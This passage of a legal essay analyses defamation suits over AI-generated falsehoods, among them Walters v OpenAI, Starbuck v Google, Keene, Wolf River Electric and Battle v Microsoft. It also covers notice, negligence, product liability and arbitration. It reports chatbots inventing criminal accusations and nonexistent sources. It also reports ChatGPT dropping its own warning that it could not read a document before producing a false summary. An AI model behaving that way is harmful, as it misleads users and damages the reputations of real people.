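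Critics compare the disclaimer to a front-page notice that some of a newspaper's stories may be false, which they say wouldn't excuse the paper for calling an innocent man an embezzler. Walters likened OpenAI to the neighborhood gossip who begins, "I don't know if this is true or not, but". He also cited *Smith v. Stewart* (2008), in which the Georgia Court of Appeals held that labeling a book fiction doesn't protect the author if readers could reasonably take a passage as describing real events in the plaintiff's life.

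Defenders reply that courts have always read words in context, and that cautionary language can change what a statement means. OpenAI cited a federal appeals court's ruling on a television host's remark that a rival network "really literally is paid Russian propaganda". The court held that no reasonable viewer would take the remark as an assertion of objective fact. OpenAI also cited *Pace v. Baker-White* (2020), where the outcome depended on hedges such as "we believe", and *Eros International v. Mangrove Partners* (2021), which involved a disclaimer about the accuracy of everything in a report.

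*Eros* is the closest of these to a general notice, but Walters pointed out that the statement there was a prediction about what a real audit "should prove". In the cases OpenAI relied on, readers could tell from the context whether the particular words were exaggeration, opinion or a guess. A line under a text box only warns users that some answers are wrong. It doesn't identify which ones, and the answer itself still reads as fact. The critics are more persuasive when the defendant can point only to a general notice.

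OpenAI had other facts in its favor. ChatGPT had told Riehl that it could not read the document before it generated a false summary of it. Riehl had the real complaint and could call the man who had supposedly filed the fake one. Quinn Emanuel stresses these circumstances and notes that under Georgia law the reasonable reader gets "time for reflection". On this narrower reading, *Walters* is about an unusually well-informed reader.

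In a passage that Goldman quotes, Cason wrote that a reasonable user like Riehl would not have believed the output "without attempting to verify it". This reasoning is still open to two objections. First, a person who decides to check a rumor already takes it seriously as a possible fact. Second, many people have no way of checking. An employer who reads a false claim that an applicant was convicted of fraud can't call a friend who would know.

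The other objection concerns the evidence. On summary judgment a court is supposed to view disputed facts in favor of the party opposing the motion, and Riehl had testified that he suspected Walters. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that Riehl had wondered whether ChatGPT had found a different, nonpublic lawsuit, but argued that no reasonable user would have thought so. OpenAI may be right about the reasonable user, but Riehl's testimony makes the separate finding about his own belief less secure, at least for the time before he spoke to Gottlieb.

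### Readers who have reasons to trust the answer

OpenAI's expert described ChatGPT as a research tool, according to Walters, even though its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said publicly that he trusted ChatGPT's answers "the least of anybody on Earth". A company that advertises its product as accurate gives users a reason to disregard a warning that it may be wrong. Quinn Emanuel doubts that courts will let disclaimers settle every case when companies increasingly market AI products as powerful, accurate research assistants.

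AI products and the ways people use them have also changed since 2023. In *One year on what Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations*, the London lawyer Nataly Tedone (2026) considers the outcome hard to dispute on its facts, but expects the court's assumption about readers to become harder to sustain as people rely on AI at work and stop checking its answers. The version of ChatGPT that Riehl used could not search the web. A system that can search does not warn users that it lacks web access, and it often displays sources next to the answer.

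In a pending suit, Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, alleges that Google's AI Overview, the summary above its search results, falsely stated that the state's attorney general had sued the company for deceptive sales practices. It says that the summary cited sources that did not support the claim, and that customers canceled contracts after seeing it. If the company can prove this, Google will have trouble arguing that reasonable readers would not have taken the accusation as fact.

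*Walters* doesn't bind judges in other states. The courts hearing the *Starbuck* and *Keene* suits against Google have declined to decide the effect of disclaimers before there is evidence, and a Munich court has rejected the defense.

AEI defends the ruling as good policy, arguing that it encourages AI companies to disclose their products' faults and invest in reducing errors, and encourages journalists to verify what a chatbot tells them. The ruling on negligence does reward a company for investing in accuracy, but the ruling on meaning, read broadly, would protect a careless company just as much as a careful one if both displayed the same warning.

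### What warnings change for users

The reasonable reader is a legal standard, so a survey of users cannot decide a case. Experiments can still show whether people respond to expressions of doubt as the argument requires.

In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with phrases like "I'm not sure, but", participants agreed with them less often and got more questions right, though they still accepted some wrong answers. Impersonal wording such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

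Source links also seem to help. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues tested 308 people on factual questions. Participants relied less on wrong answers when the system gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. But a supporting explanation made them rely more on both right and wrong answers.

In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found that longer explanations made users more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. Users judged accuracy better when the researchers changed the wording to match the model's confidence.

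Participants in these experiments were answering test questions, and people may respond differently to an accusation against a neighbor or a job applicant. The experiments also tested wording inside the answer, not a permanent notice under the text box. But the results give some reason to doubt that a general warning elsewhere on the screen makes readers less likely to believe a detailed false accusation with names, dates and a case number.

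A specific warning is therefore more useful to both the reader and the company's lawyers. Quinn Emanuel advises developers to warn users when the model lacks access to the information they request. ChatGPT gave Riehl this warning in its first reply but wrongly abandoned it when he pasted the same link again. If it had kept refusing, it would not have produced the accusation.

General notices may still help a company show that it took some care, which matters if the plaintiff has to prove negligence. But they do little to protect the person accused, because a user who copies the accusation into an email usually leaves out the notice. Bloomberg Government concludes that "Disclaimers alone are insufficient" and recommends human review for sensitive subjects such as crime. A business can have someone review a report before publishing it, but OpenAI told the Georgia court that nobody could feasibly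 review every ChatGPT answer before a user sees it.

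## What changes once the company has been told of the falsehood?

A complaint identifies which answers a company needs to review, though OpenAI may be right that nobody can review every ChatGPT answer in advance. *Notice* means telling the company that its system is producing a specified falsehood. A company can hardly know that a statement about a stranger is false if it has never heard of the statement. After notice, doing nothing may be reckless, and recklessness is enough for actual malice. Walters never asked OpenAI for a correction, so his case did not test this.

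### The case for liability after notice

In a newspaper case, notice often comes too late to help the plaintiff, because courts judge actual malice by what the publisher believed at the time of publication, and a denial usually arrives afterward. In *Sullivan*, the Supreme Court held that the New York Times's failure to retract the advertisement was not adequate proof of malice. But a chatbot composes a new answer each time, so every repetition of a false accusation after a complaint is a new publication, made when the company has information it previously lacked.

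Volokh's argument for liability after notice follows from this and from his comparison with a bookstore that keeps selling a book it knows to be defamatory. He applied it to a suit against Google in *Conservative Activist Robby Starbuck Alleges Massive Defamation by Google AI* (2025), a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, the blog he founded. If Google's executives and lawyers knew about the false statements and the company went on publishing them, he wrote, that "might be seen as enough" to show actual malice. Because the argument depends on the company's knowledge, a court doesn't have to decide whether a program can know anything and can instead ask which employees read the complaint and what they did next.

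AI companies can reply that outputs vary from run to run, as Riehl and Walters found when they could not reproduce the false accusation of embezzlement. This variation makes it hard for a company to tell whether it has fixed the problem, and a model that stops producing one false sentence may produce another with different details. This is a good reason to ask how closely a later falsehood must match the complaint. If a woman reports that a chatbot falsely calls her a fraudster, the company has reason to doubt any answer that accuses her of fraud, but it has learned little about an answer that falsely accuses her of drunk driving.

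Complaints can also be false. A man with a real fraud conviction may tell the company that the AI made it up. In *Edwards v. National Audubon Society* (1977), a federal appeals court held that a publisher need not believe a denial, because people accused of wrongdoing commonly deny it. A complaint therefore doesn't by itself show that the company knew the accusation was false. It is much stronger evidence if it includes something the company can check, such as that an article the AI cited does not exist. It is harder to check a complaint that the AI confused two people with the same name, because the conviction is real and the company has to find out whose it is.

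The most serious worry is that a duty to block false statements will lead companies to remove true ones. Investigating a complaint takes time and blocking an answer is quick, so a politician with a criminal conviction might be able to hide it by complaining. Volokh acknowledges more broadly, in The Volokh Conspiracy's *"Large Libel Models" Lawsuits, the Aggregate Costs of Liability*, that allowing any claims against AI companies will bring many more, "sound or not".

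The actual malice rule reduces this pressure when the complaint comes from a public figure. A company that investigates and honestly concludes that the statement is true is not liable, even if that conclusion is wrong. The company has less protection against private people, who usually need to prove only negligence. These objections justify requiring a specific complaint with some supporting evidence, but they don't excuse a company that ignores such a complaint.

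### Starbuck's suits against Meta and Google

Robby Starbuck, an activist who campaigns against corporate diversity programs, has sued two AI companies. He sued Meta in Delaware in April 2025 because its AI had falsely said he took part in the January 6, 2021 riot at the US Capitol. He says he was in Tennessee that day. Fortune reported that he sought more than $5 million and that Meta said it had already released updates to improve its models. Brittain (2025) reported in *Google asks court to dismiss conservative influencer's AI defamation lawsuit* that the parties settled in August 2025 and that Starbuck took on an advisory role with Meta. No court ruled on whether Meta was liable.

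In the *Complaint* he filed against Google in October 2025, Starbuck (2025) alleges that its chatbot Bard falsely described him as an admirer of the white supremacist Richard Spencer and generated arguments for executing him. He says he first warned the company in December 2023, in a post on X that tagged Google and its chief executive, and that a Google employee who had tested Bard contacted him the same day. In February 2024, he says, he posted again and tagged a senior director for Bard, who began following his account. Two days later, according to the complaint, the employee wrote that she had tried to help, had failed and had resigned.

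The suit concerns 22 later outputs, which Starbuck dates to between August 14 and October 17, 2025. He attributes most to Gemma, a Google chatbot, and the rest to Gemini or to Google's AI generally. Nine falsely describe sexual misconduct or accusations of it, including the rape of a minor. Four falsely connect him with the Capitol riot. The others include false claims that he violated a restraining order and that he shot a man in Nashville over a parking space. According to Starbuck, the systems also invented accusers and attributed nonexistent articles to real journalists.

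Starbuck's lawyers sent letters to Google on July 31 and August 12, 2025, before any of the 22 outputs. He says Google's legal support team confirmed receiving them.

Google said publicly that the suit mostly dealt with Bard hallucinations it had addressed in 2023, PPC Land reported. That statement doesn't address the claims about the 22 outputs from 2025. In court, according to Brittain, Google argued that Starbuck had deliberately misused its tools to produce the statements and had not named "a single person who was actually misled". Judge Adams fully denied Google's motion to dismiss on July 24, 2026.

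### Who received the outputs?

On publication, Google argued that Starbuck had not shown who received the outputs or in what circumstances. He relied partly on two encounters in 2025. In one, a woman asked him whether it was true that "all those women" had accused him. Her mothers' group had been discussing whether to support his business causes, and a member had found a false biography of him generated by Google's AI. In the other, a stranger said that something he had read on Google's AI had led him to believe Starbuck took part in the Capitol riot.

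Judge Adams held that Starbuck did not have to name either person in the complaint. Starbuck's lawyer acknowledged at the hearing that leaving them unnamed would probably become a problem later, when they would have to testify. Starbuck also did not say when in 2025 the two conversations took place. Google suggested that the false statements might have reached these people before Google received the letters, but Adams declined to assume this against Starbuck.

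Starbuck's other evidence was Gemini's figure of 2,843,917 users. Adams let that allegation stand and inferred from it that at least some of those users had received the 22 outputs.

This figure is weak evidence. A chatbot normally answers from its training and the current conversation, without access to records of what it told other users, so the number may be another hallucination. Starbuck also appears to date Gemini's statement to September 9, 2025, which means the figure could not include people who received the four outputs from October. Google's own records should be much better evidence.

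Even accurate user numbers would not show why people were asking. The Volokh Conspiracy distinguishes people who might have been deceived about Starbuck from people who already knew about the hallucinations and were investigating them. Some exchanges in the complaint look like investigation; for instance, somebody pressed Gemma about its accusations and asked how many victims there were. The woman from the mothers' group may matter more than millions of unidentified users, because she seems to have taken the false accusation seriously.

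Delaware law makes one part of his case easier to prove than Walters's was in Georgia. Adams noted that a Delaware plaintiff need not prove that the recipient believed the statement, only that a third party would understand it as defamatory. A defendant there could not defeat the claim just by showing that a reader like Riehl saw through the falsehood.

### Bringing malice home to a person

For the purposes of the motion, both sides accepted that Starbuck is a public figure, so he must prove that the people at Google responsible for the publication acted with actual malice.

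The rule also comes from *Sullivan*. The New York Times had articles in its files that contradicted parts of the advertisement, but the Supreme Court held that this did not prove the newspaper knew the advertisement was false. Without this rule, a plaintiff could combine facts known to different employees and attribute to the company a belief that none of them held.

A reporter and an editor are usually responsible for a newspaper story. It is much harder to say who is responsible for one answer from Gemini. Engineers train the model, other employees write its instructions or maintain its filters, and a complaint may go to a lawyer who does none of this. Google argued that Starbuck's letters had gone to its legal department, not to anyone he had identified as responsible for the outputs.

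Adams found no binding authority requiring him to notify those people directly. She was also unconvinced that Google's legal department had no responsibility for policing the outputs, and said that managing an AI tool is "certainly a team effort".

This is a sensible way to treat notice at the start of a case, since an outsider cannot know how Google handles complaints. If a letter to the legal department could never count as notice, a company could avoid knowledge by keeping complaints away from its engineers. But an unread letter in the legal department would not prove that an engineer knew a statement was false, just as the articles in the Times's files did not prove knowledge there. Starbuck needs emails, complaint records or testimony showing who read the letters and whether those people could have acted on them.

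The contents of the letters matter as much as who read them. Neither side gave the letters to the court, so Adams did not know which false statements they identified, if any. She described a possible scenario in which the letters identified the same 22 statements and reached the people who police Google's AI, who could have taken corrective action but did not. Every listed output came after the letters, so the letters could have identified those statements only if earlier outputs had made the same accusations.

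If the letters complained about false accusations of sexual assault, for example, they would be strong evidence about later accusations of the same kind but weak evidence about the false story of the parking lot shooting, which appeared in October. A general request to stop defaming Starbuck would be even weaker evidence. Google also objected that Starbuck had not explained how it could have fixed the problem, but Adams knew of no binding case requiring Starbuck to explain this in the complaint.

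The posts on X are less useful because they concerned Bard and statements that are not part of the claim. But Adams declined to disregard them, because Google had merged Bard into Gemini in February 2024 and she thought the two systems might share a defamatory design. The posts could show that some Google employees had long known that the company's AI invented things about this man. Knowing that is more than a general awareness of hallucinations, but less than knowing that a particular accusation two years later is false.

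Adams also counted the invented sources in Starbuck's favor, since courts accept fabrication as evidence of actual malice. That inference is weaker for an AI system than for a reporter, because a reporter who makes up an interview knows it never happened, while an AI system can generate a nonexistent article without any employee knowing. After a complaint, though, the company can easily find out that the source doesn't exist and the accusation is unsupported.

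### The theory that the chatbot confessed

Starbuck also claims that Google meant to defame him. He relies on a Gemini output that attributed the falsehoods to "deliberate, engineered bias" against people with whom Google executives disagree politically. A later output gave Google's supposed motive as silencing a critic of its censorship policies.

Google suggested that manipulative prompts had produced these statements. Adams refused to assume this before discovery. She reasoned that Google's AI might be able to examine its own programming, find that Google had designed it to defame people like Starbuck, and report this accurately. If so, Google would have acted deliberately. She called the theory "sensational" but let it proceed. Calvert (2026) takes up this point in *Defamation by AI Hallucination*.

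The Volokh Conspiracy calls these supposed admissions "red herrings". In Volokh's view, statements by a defendant's AI about the facts and the law are neither admissions by the company nor evidence that they are true. Google's employees did not write them, and Google did not authorize the program to speak about the company's motives.

Volokh is probably right, because a prompt can lead a chatbot to produce a confession as well as a false accusation, and confident wording is not evidence that either is accurate. Starbuck's own complaint says that Bard falsely told him in 2023 that Google had acknowledged its error and apologized. He therefore has to rely on one chatbot's confession about Google's conduct while maintaining that another chatbot's account of it was false.

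If Google engineered such a bias, its training data, system instructions or employee messages should contain better evidence of it. Discovery may let Starbuck look for that evidence. Until he finds some, the letters are stronger evidence of actual malice than Gemini's explanation of its own behavior.

### Damages and the limits of the ruling

Google argued that Tennessee law should govern the claim and that Starbuck had failed to allege the damages that law requires. Tennessee does not recognize defamation per se, but its Supreme Court has held that a plaintiff can rely on humiliation or emotional distress without proving financial loss.

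Starbuck says he has received death threats and that the outputs make him fear an attack on himself or his family. Adams found these allegations sufficient under Tennessee law. She did not have to choose between Tennessee and Delaware law, because Google had not argued that the allegations were insufficient under Delaware law. Starbuck is asking for more than $15 million, punitive damages, and an order preventing Google from republishing statements that a court has found defamatory.

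The ruling is a modest victory for the plaintiff because Delaware's pleading rules are unusually permissive, as *Can AI Libel You?* (Volokh and Bambauer, 2026) discusses. Google wanted Adams to apply a stricter test because weak defamation suits can discourage speech, but she found no Delaware case that clearly required one.

Claims Journal (2026) wrote that Adams "punted" on the novel questions, including whether AI output can be defamatory. As of mid-November 2026, Volokh's running collection of posts on AI libel showed no further ruling in the case.

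### Keene and the falsehood that came back

James Keene's suit against Google may test the effect of notice more directly, because he alleges that the same falsehood returned a year after he reported it. The case began in Illinois state court and moved to federal court in Chicago in September 2025.

Keene alleges that in late May 2025 Google's AI Overviews falsely stated that he was serving life in prison, and later that the sentence was for murdering three women. According to Bot Mutiny, he says he complained on May 27 and May 31, and again after another statement on June 27. He also says Google privately apologized and blamed an unknown error by its AI.

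Google asked the court to dismiss Keene's suit, arguing that ordinary users would not take AI Overviews as fact because of their disclaimers, as Mealey's reported in *Google* (2026). In September 2026 Judge Thomas Durkin allowed part of the suit to continue and treated the presence of a disclaimer as a disputed fact. Keene's claim had to meet the federal plausibility test, so its survival means somewhat more than the survival of Starbuck's claim.

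Keene filed an amended complaint on October 14. It contains a single claim of libel per se, omits material tied to an exhibit that he says the court dismissed, and adds outputs from 2026. The most important of these outputs is an AI Overview dated June 15, which falsely stated that he was serving a life sentence in Butner, North Carolina.

That error seems to come from confusing Keene with another man. The television series about Keene is based on how he befriended a suspected serial killer in prison to help the FBI, and the suspected killer received a life sentence. If Google had investigated Keene's first complaint, it could have found both the error and its likely cause.

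The alleged apology could help Keene show that someone at Google acted with actual malice. If he can prove the apology was made, it would suggest that an employee read his complaint and accepted that the statement about the life sentence was false. Keene would still have to show that the people responsible for AI Overviews knew this and consciously disregarded the risk that the statement would be repeated. A reasonable fix that failed would suggest an honest mistake or, at most, negligence. An apology followed by no serious attempt to prevent the error would be much more damaging to Google.

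Keene will find it harder to show that he had warned Google about the other new statements. According to Bot Mutiny, he alleges that the summaries called him a "successful drug/gun dealer" in July 2026 and a "former drug-dealing kingpin" in September. He says he never sold guns and was never a kingpin. But Keene did go to prison before he worked with the FBI, and his early complaints about a false life sentence may not have warned Google about exaggerations of his actual past. A court would have to compare each new statement with what he had reported.

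Keene lists people who he says saw the same or similar results, which gives him a clearer way to prove publication than a chatbot's estimate. The first page of his amended complaint asks for at least $2.5 million, but a later paragraph gives the figure as "$250.000.000", with periods instead of commas. Google had not responded to the amended complaint by October 15.

The dispute over Starbuck's letters suggests that an accused person's complaint should quote the false statement, identify the product, prompt and date, and include evidence that the statement is false. Screenshots from other users can help prove publication. Asking the company for a written reply can also help, because the reply may identify an employee who understood the complaint before the system repeated the accusation.

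## What must a private person prove, and could the model count as a defective product?

Many people learn of a false accusation only after it has harmed them, so they had no chance to warn the company. A private person in that position can usually sue for negligence without proving that anyone knew the statement was false. In a newspaper case, the jury asks whether the reporter called the subject or checked the court file. When a model writes the statement, the jury has to look at employees' earlier decisions: which training data to use, how readily the model should answer without good information, whether to test it on questions about real people, and whether to release it.

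The judge in *Walters* refused to treat releasing the model as negligent in itself. A plaintiff therefore has to name a precaution that a reasonable company would have taken and show that it would probably have prevented the falsehood. Henderson and colleagues conclude that liability for a model's output depends on the technical details of its design, so most plaintiffs will need an expert witness and access to the company's records.

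### What a precaution is worth

American courts often explain reasonable care with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor with nobody aboard. Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). Leaving out the precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

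Courts seldom have real numbers to put into the formula, but an example with hypothetical figures shows which facts matter. Suppose an AI search tool writes 100 million summaries a year that connect a named person or business with a crime or lawsuit, and one in 100,000 makes a false accusation. That is 1,000 false accusations a year. The average loss from each is $5,000, because most readers do nothing but a few withdraw a job offer or cancel a contract. The expected harm is therefore $5 million a year, or 5 cents per summary.

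The company could add an output filter, a separate program that blocks or changes an answer before the user sees it. This filter would check whether the cited pages support the accusation. It would cost $2 million a year, or 2 cents per summary, and stop 60% of the false accusations, which would prevent 3 cents of harm per summary. Because the harm prevented is greater than the filter's cost, the company is negligent if it leaves the filter out.

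A company would not have to pay people $1 to review each summary, because the filter leaves only 2 cents of expected harm for them to prevent. OpenAI's argument that nobody could feasibly review every answer is therefore a good reason not to hire reviewers, but it doesn't excuse omitting a cheap automatic check.

The result can easily change. If the average loss were $2,000, the filter would prevent only 1.2 cents of harm per summary, and the company could leave it out. The burden also includes the accurate answers the filter blocks by mistake. If it withheld 500,000 true reports a year, each worth $3 to someone deciding whom to hire, its annual cost would rise to $3.5 million, more than the $3 million of harm it prevents. The company can measure most of these quantities, but neither side can easily measure the harm.

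A complaint changes the calculation for the name it concerns. If the tool repeats the same false accusation in half of its answers about a roofing firm, P is far higher than one in 100,000, and a precaution limited to that firm may cost very little.

The plaintiff must also prove causation. A filter that stops 60% of false accusations would probably have stopped this one, but courts are wary of deciding causation from a percentage alone. An expert could provide better evidence by running the filter on the disputed summary.

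### Industry practice and safer designs

Quinn Emanuel suggests that developers may defeat negligence claims by showing that they had robust safeguards consistent with industry practice. OpenAI's evidence of its safeguards helped it win *Walters*.

But following industry practice isn't a complete defense. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats without working radios missed storm warnings and lost their barges. Most tug owners did not supply radios, but Hand, who also wrote that opinion, held the owners of these two tugs liable because an entire industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. A court could likewise hold AI companies liable even if all of them omitted the same inexpensive check.

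The other test is whether a safer design was feasible when the company released the system. The plaintiff must show that a particular change would have reduced false accusations at a reasonable cost, not that the model could have been free of error. Volokh calls design-defect law a helpful analogy for these claims in *More Negligence Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies* (The Volokh Conspiracy). He worries about juries judging technical designs, but notes that the same worry applies equally to cars, pharmaceuticals and surgery.

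He also takes seriously the objection that liability will slow innovation. But he writes in The Volokh Conspiracy that American law has generally allowed design claims against other industries despite that effect, on the theory that innovation should not come at the expense of the people new products injure.

A safeguard can protect the company that adopts it and provide evidence against companies that don't. If one search company checks its sources before displaying an accusation, a plaintiff suing a competitor can point to that check as proof that it was feasible. The check doesn't prove that the competitor was negligent, because it might cost more or work less well in the competitor's system.

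Adopting safeguards also carries some legal risk, because a company that tests its model and finds that it often accuses people falsely has a record that it knew about the problem. This could tempt a company not to test. But Nina Brown, whose product liability theory appears below, would count a failure to test as a possible design defect, so ignorance would protect the company less.

Evidence law removes another reason to hesitate over adding safeguards. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 407, which many states follow in some form, a plaintiff can't use a repair made after an injury to prove negligence or a defective design, but can use it to show that the repair was feasible if the company denies that. Since a jury is likely to be more forgiving of an imperfect filter than of no filter, a company is probably better off adopting safeguards and recording how well they work.

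### Wolf River Electric's lost customers

John Goldberg, a tort scholar at Harvard, thinks AI companies are much more exposed to defamation claims than traditional internet platforms. But he says much will depend on which kinds of false accusation occur often, according to Volokh's *John Goldberg (Harvard) on "Large Libel Models"*. Wolf River Electric's pending suit against Google involves a kind that could be common, in which a local business's customers read an AI search summary that contains a false statement about the business.

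Wolf River Electric, a solar company, alleges in its complaint in *LTL LED, LLC v. Google LLC* (2025) that its employees discovered a false statement about the company in Google's AI Overview in September 2024. The overview said that Minnesota's attorney general was suing Wolf River for misleading customers about savings, pressuring them and hiding fees. According to the complaint, two of the overview's four cited sources never mentioned Wolf River and were about a real 2022 lawsuit against other solar companies.

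Wolf River alleges that different searches produced different versions of the falsehood. One summary falsely said that the attorney general had sued Wolf River along with several solar lenders in March 2024, although the company does not lend money. Another falsely implied that it was among the companies whose settlements had returned more than $300,000 to consumers. Google's autocomplete suggested "Wolf River Electric lawsuit" to people who typed the company's name. A notice that generative AI is experimental appeared only if the reader clicked "Show more".

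If these allegations are true, the likely cause was conflation, and Wolf River can make a more specific argument about care than Walters could. Checking whether each cited page named the company would have flagged two of the four citations. But the original complaint doesn't make this argument; it alleges knowing and malicious falsehoods without identifying a safeguard that Google should have used. If Wolf River can't prove that Google knew the statements were false, it will need evidence about the design of AI Overviews.

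Its evidence of harm is unusually concrete. Wolf River Electric describes four customers or prospective customers who turned away between March 3 and March 11, 2025:

- One ended a $39,680 contract after finding lawsuits when he "Googled" the company.
- One declined a $26,400 proposal after reading online, falsely, that the attorney general was suing Wolf River.
- One ended a $150,000 contract even after the chief executive explained that Google's statements were false.
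- A nonprofit ended a $147,400 solar project and a $26,644 lighting project, citing several lawsuits with the attorney general's office, though Wolf River says there were none.

These projects total about $390,000. Justin Nielsen, who co-founded the company, said that when customers see such a red flag, "it's damn near impossible to win them back", according to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*.

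Wolf River's complaint asks for more than $50,000 on each of three defamation counts, but a letter served with it put the company's losses for 2024 alone at $24.7 million. In June 2025 the company estimated its damages at between $110 million and $210 million, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) reports.

The four named customers are good evidence that the summaries did some harm, but they don't come close to proving these totals. All of them left in 2025, so their contracts aren't part of the $24.7 million claimed for 2024. The company also lost less in profit than the contracts' full price, since it no longer has to buy and install the panels. To recover tens of millions of dollars, Wolf River would have to separate the effect of the false summaries from everything else that affected its sales.

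Some customers may also have heard the false claim elsewhere. According to the complaint, a Reddit user repeated it in February 2025, and competitors were using it too. To recover for that harm, Wolf River would have to show that the Reddit user and the competitors got the claim from Google.

The Volokh Conspiracy considers the case considerably stronger than some earlier AI libel suits because the company appears to be a private plaintiff with tangible losses. Google moved the case to federal court on June 9, 2025, but Judge Jeffrey Bryan sent it back to Minnesota state court in January 2026 because Google had missed the 30-day deadline. No court had decided the merits by early 2026, and Quinn Emanuel described the case in February as still in pretrial. According to Volokh, the plaintiffs now include four of the company's officers, whom some AI Overviews named.

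### When a plaintiff has no canceled contracts

In its letter, Wolf River also claimed presumed damages, which do not require proof of a specific loss. But the Minnesota Supreme Court applied the *Gertz* limit in *Maethner v. Someplace Safe* (2019), so a private plaintiff must prove actual malice to recover presumed damages when the statement involves a matter of public concern. A court would very probably find that a consumer fraud suit by the attorney general is such a matter.

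An individual falsely accused of fraud may have no contracts or customer emails as evidence of financial loss, but *Gertz* defines actual injury to also include humiliation, mental anguish and damaged standing in the community. Testimony from a friend who stopped calling or a colleague who heard the accusation could therefore support a claim, though the plaintiff must still connect the injury to the AI's statement.

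A false answer given privately to one employer might also qualify for presumed damages. In *Dun & Bradstreet v. Greenmoss Builders* (1985), a credit agency falsely told five subscribers that a building contractor had filed for bankruptcy. The Supreme Court allowed presumed and punitive damages without proof of actual malice because the report did not involve a matter of public concern. A chatbot's answer about a little-known job applicant resembles that report, since few people see it and it concerns a private person. But if the answer falsely accuses the applicant of a serious crime, the AI company can argue that crime is a matter of public concern regardless of who is accused.

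### Battle's case goes to arbitration

Jeffery Battle sued Microsoft after Bing's AI summary falsely attributed to him the conviction of Jeffrey Battle, a member of the Portland Seven, a group that tried to join the Taliban. The plaintiff, who had no lawyer, sued for negligence and strict product liability as well as libel (*Battle v. Microsoft Corporation*, U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland, 2024). The case could have produced an early ruling on these questions, but Judge Lydia Kay Griggsby sent the whole dispute to arbitration without deciding any of the claims.

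Battle opened a Microsoft account in December 2003. The company's terms required account holders to arbitrate disputes "concerning" its services, including Bing and Copilot, and defined a dispute to be "as broad as it can be". Microsoft said he had accepted the latest terms on October 12, 2023, by clicking "Next". He had sued three months earlier, and he accused Microsoft of adding new arbitration agreements afterward. Griggsby found no evidence of fraud and noted that the August 2022 version of the clause was materially identical.

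She reasoned that Battle's claims arose from his use of Bing and Copilot. That is debatable, because the injury in defamation comes from what other people read, and the summary would have been just as harmful if he had never opened an account. But Battle did not answer the substance of Microsoft's arguments. A plaintiff with a lawyer might argue that a contract about using a service doesn't cover false statements about its users that the service shows to strangers.

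People who have never agreed to a company's terms can more easily avoid arbitration, because it depends on consent. But many people falsely accused by a chatbot will have an account with its maker, and some discovered the accusation by using the chatbot.

Under Microsoft's terms, the arbitrator could award Battle the same damages as a court. The filing fee was $225 under Microsoft's *Consumer Demand for Arbitration before the American Arbitration Association* (2026), which covered claims before September 30, 2026. Microsoft now directs claimants to allow 60 days for an informal settlement, then file with JAMS, another arbitration provider, for a $250 fee.

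According to Knowing Machines' *Battle v. Microsoft*, Battle also wanted an order permanently removing the false information from Bing's results. The terms allowed the arbitrator to order changes for Battle's benefit, but not relief that would affect others. Later plaintiffs lose more, because they get no public ruling on whether Microsoft should have checked that a biography described only one man.

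### The product liability alternative

In *Bots Behaving Badly*, Nina Brown proposes treating the chatbot as a product to avoid the search for a guilty state of mind. Brown argues that product liability law already has ways to assess the fault of designers and manufacturers, and that courts could use it instead of defamation law or as a guide to fault within a defamation case.

In her view, a model could have a design defect if the company built it in a way that made defamatory statements likely. Her examples, as Jotwell summarizes them, include training on data full of falsehoods, favoring sensational content over accuracy, and failing to test the system or take steps to reduce hallucinations. The accused person would not need to have bought or used the chatbot, since product liability law also protects bystanders, such as a pedestrian hit by a car with defective brakes.

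Courts have often refused to treat information as a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), readers who ate poisonous mushrooms after relying on a mushroom guide sued its publisher, and a federal appeals court rejected their claims. The court gave a "high priority" to the free exchange of ideas and feared that liability would discourage authors, according to the Free Speech Center's *How Does the First Amendment Govern Liability for AI*. But the court suggested that software might be a product if it fails to yield the result it was designed for.

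That suggestion helps Brown, as does Judge Conway's decision to let design claims against Character.AI proceed. But Conway treated the app as a product only to the extent that the claims arose from defects in the app rather than from the ideas or expression in it. A false accusation harms people through the meaning of its words, so it is hard to treat as a defect in the app. The plaintiff would have to argue that the defect is the missing check on sources and that the false sentence is only its result.

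Reputational loss is another difficulty, because product law developed mainly to compensate people for physical injury and damaged property. Under the economic loss rule, a buyer generally can't use product law to recover purely financial losses. Brown does not think the rule defeats her theory. One reason for the rule is that a buyer can negotiate a warranty, but that reason hardly applies to a person who has never dealt with the AI company. Still, a court would have to extend product law to an injury that defamation law already covers, and would want a reason to do so.

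A truly strict product claim would probably fail under the First Amendment, because *Gertz* forbids liability without fault for defamation, at least on matters of public concern. Public figures would have even more trouble, since the Supreme Court held in *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988) that they can't avoid the actual malice rule by suing for emotional distress instead. Jotwell's reviewer, Margot Kaminski, also doubts that Brown's approach will survive the Court's recent emphasis on the speaker's state of mind, as in *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), which concerned threats.

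Brown's theory is therefore most useful for deciding whether a company was negligent. Many states already judge a design defect by comparing the product with a reasonable alternative, a test close to the Hand formula. A private plaintiff can bring an ordinary defamation claim and use the alternative design to prove negligence, without having to persuade a judge that words are a product.

Congress could settle whether an AI system is a product. In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products and let people bring federal product liability claims against their developers. As introduced, it covers reputational injury as well as physical and financial harm. The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee, and unless Congress enacts it or something similar, plaintiffs must rely mainly on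 state law. A statute could not remove the constitutional requirement of fault, so someone in Battle's position would probably still have to show what Microsoft should have built differently.

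## Does Section 230 protect the company that runs the model?

A falsely accused person with good evidence of negligence and lost income may still lose if Section 230 bars the suit. This 1996 US federal law shields online services from liability for information provided by someone else, and it overrides conflicting state law, including defamation law. Whether it protects an AI company depends on who "provided" the words its model composed.

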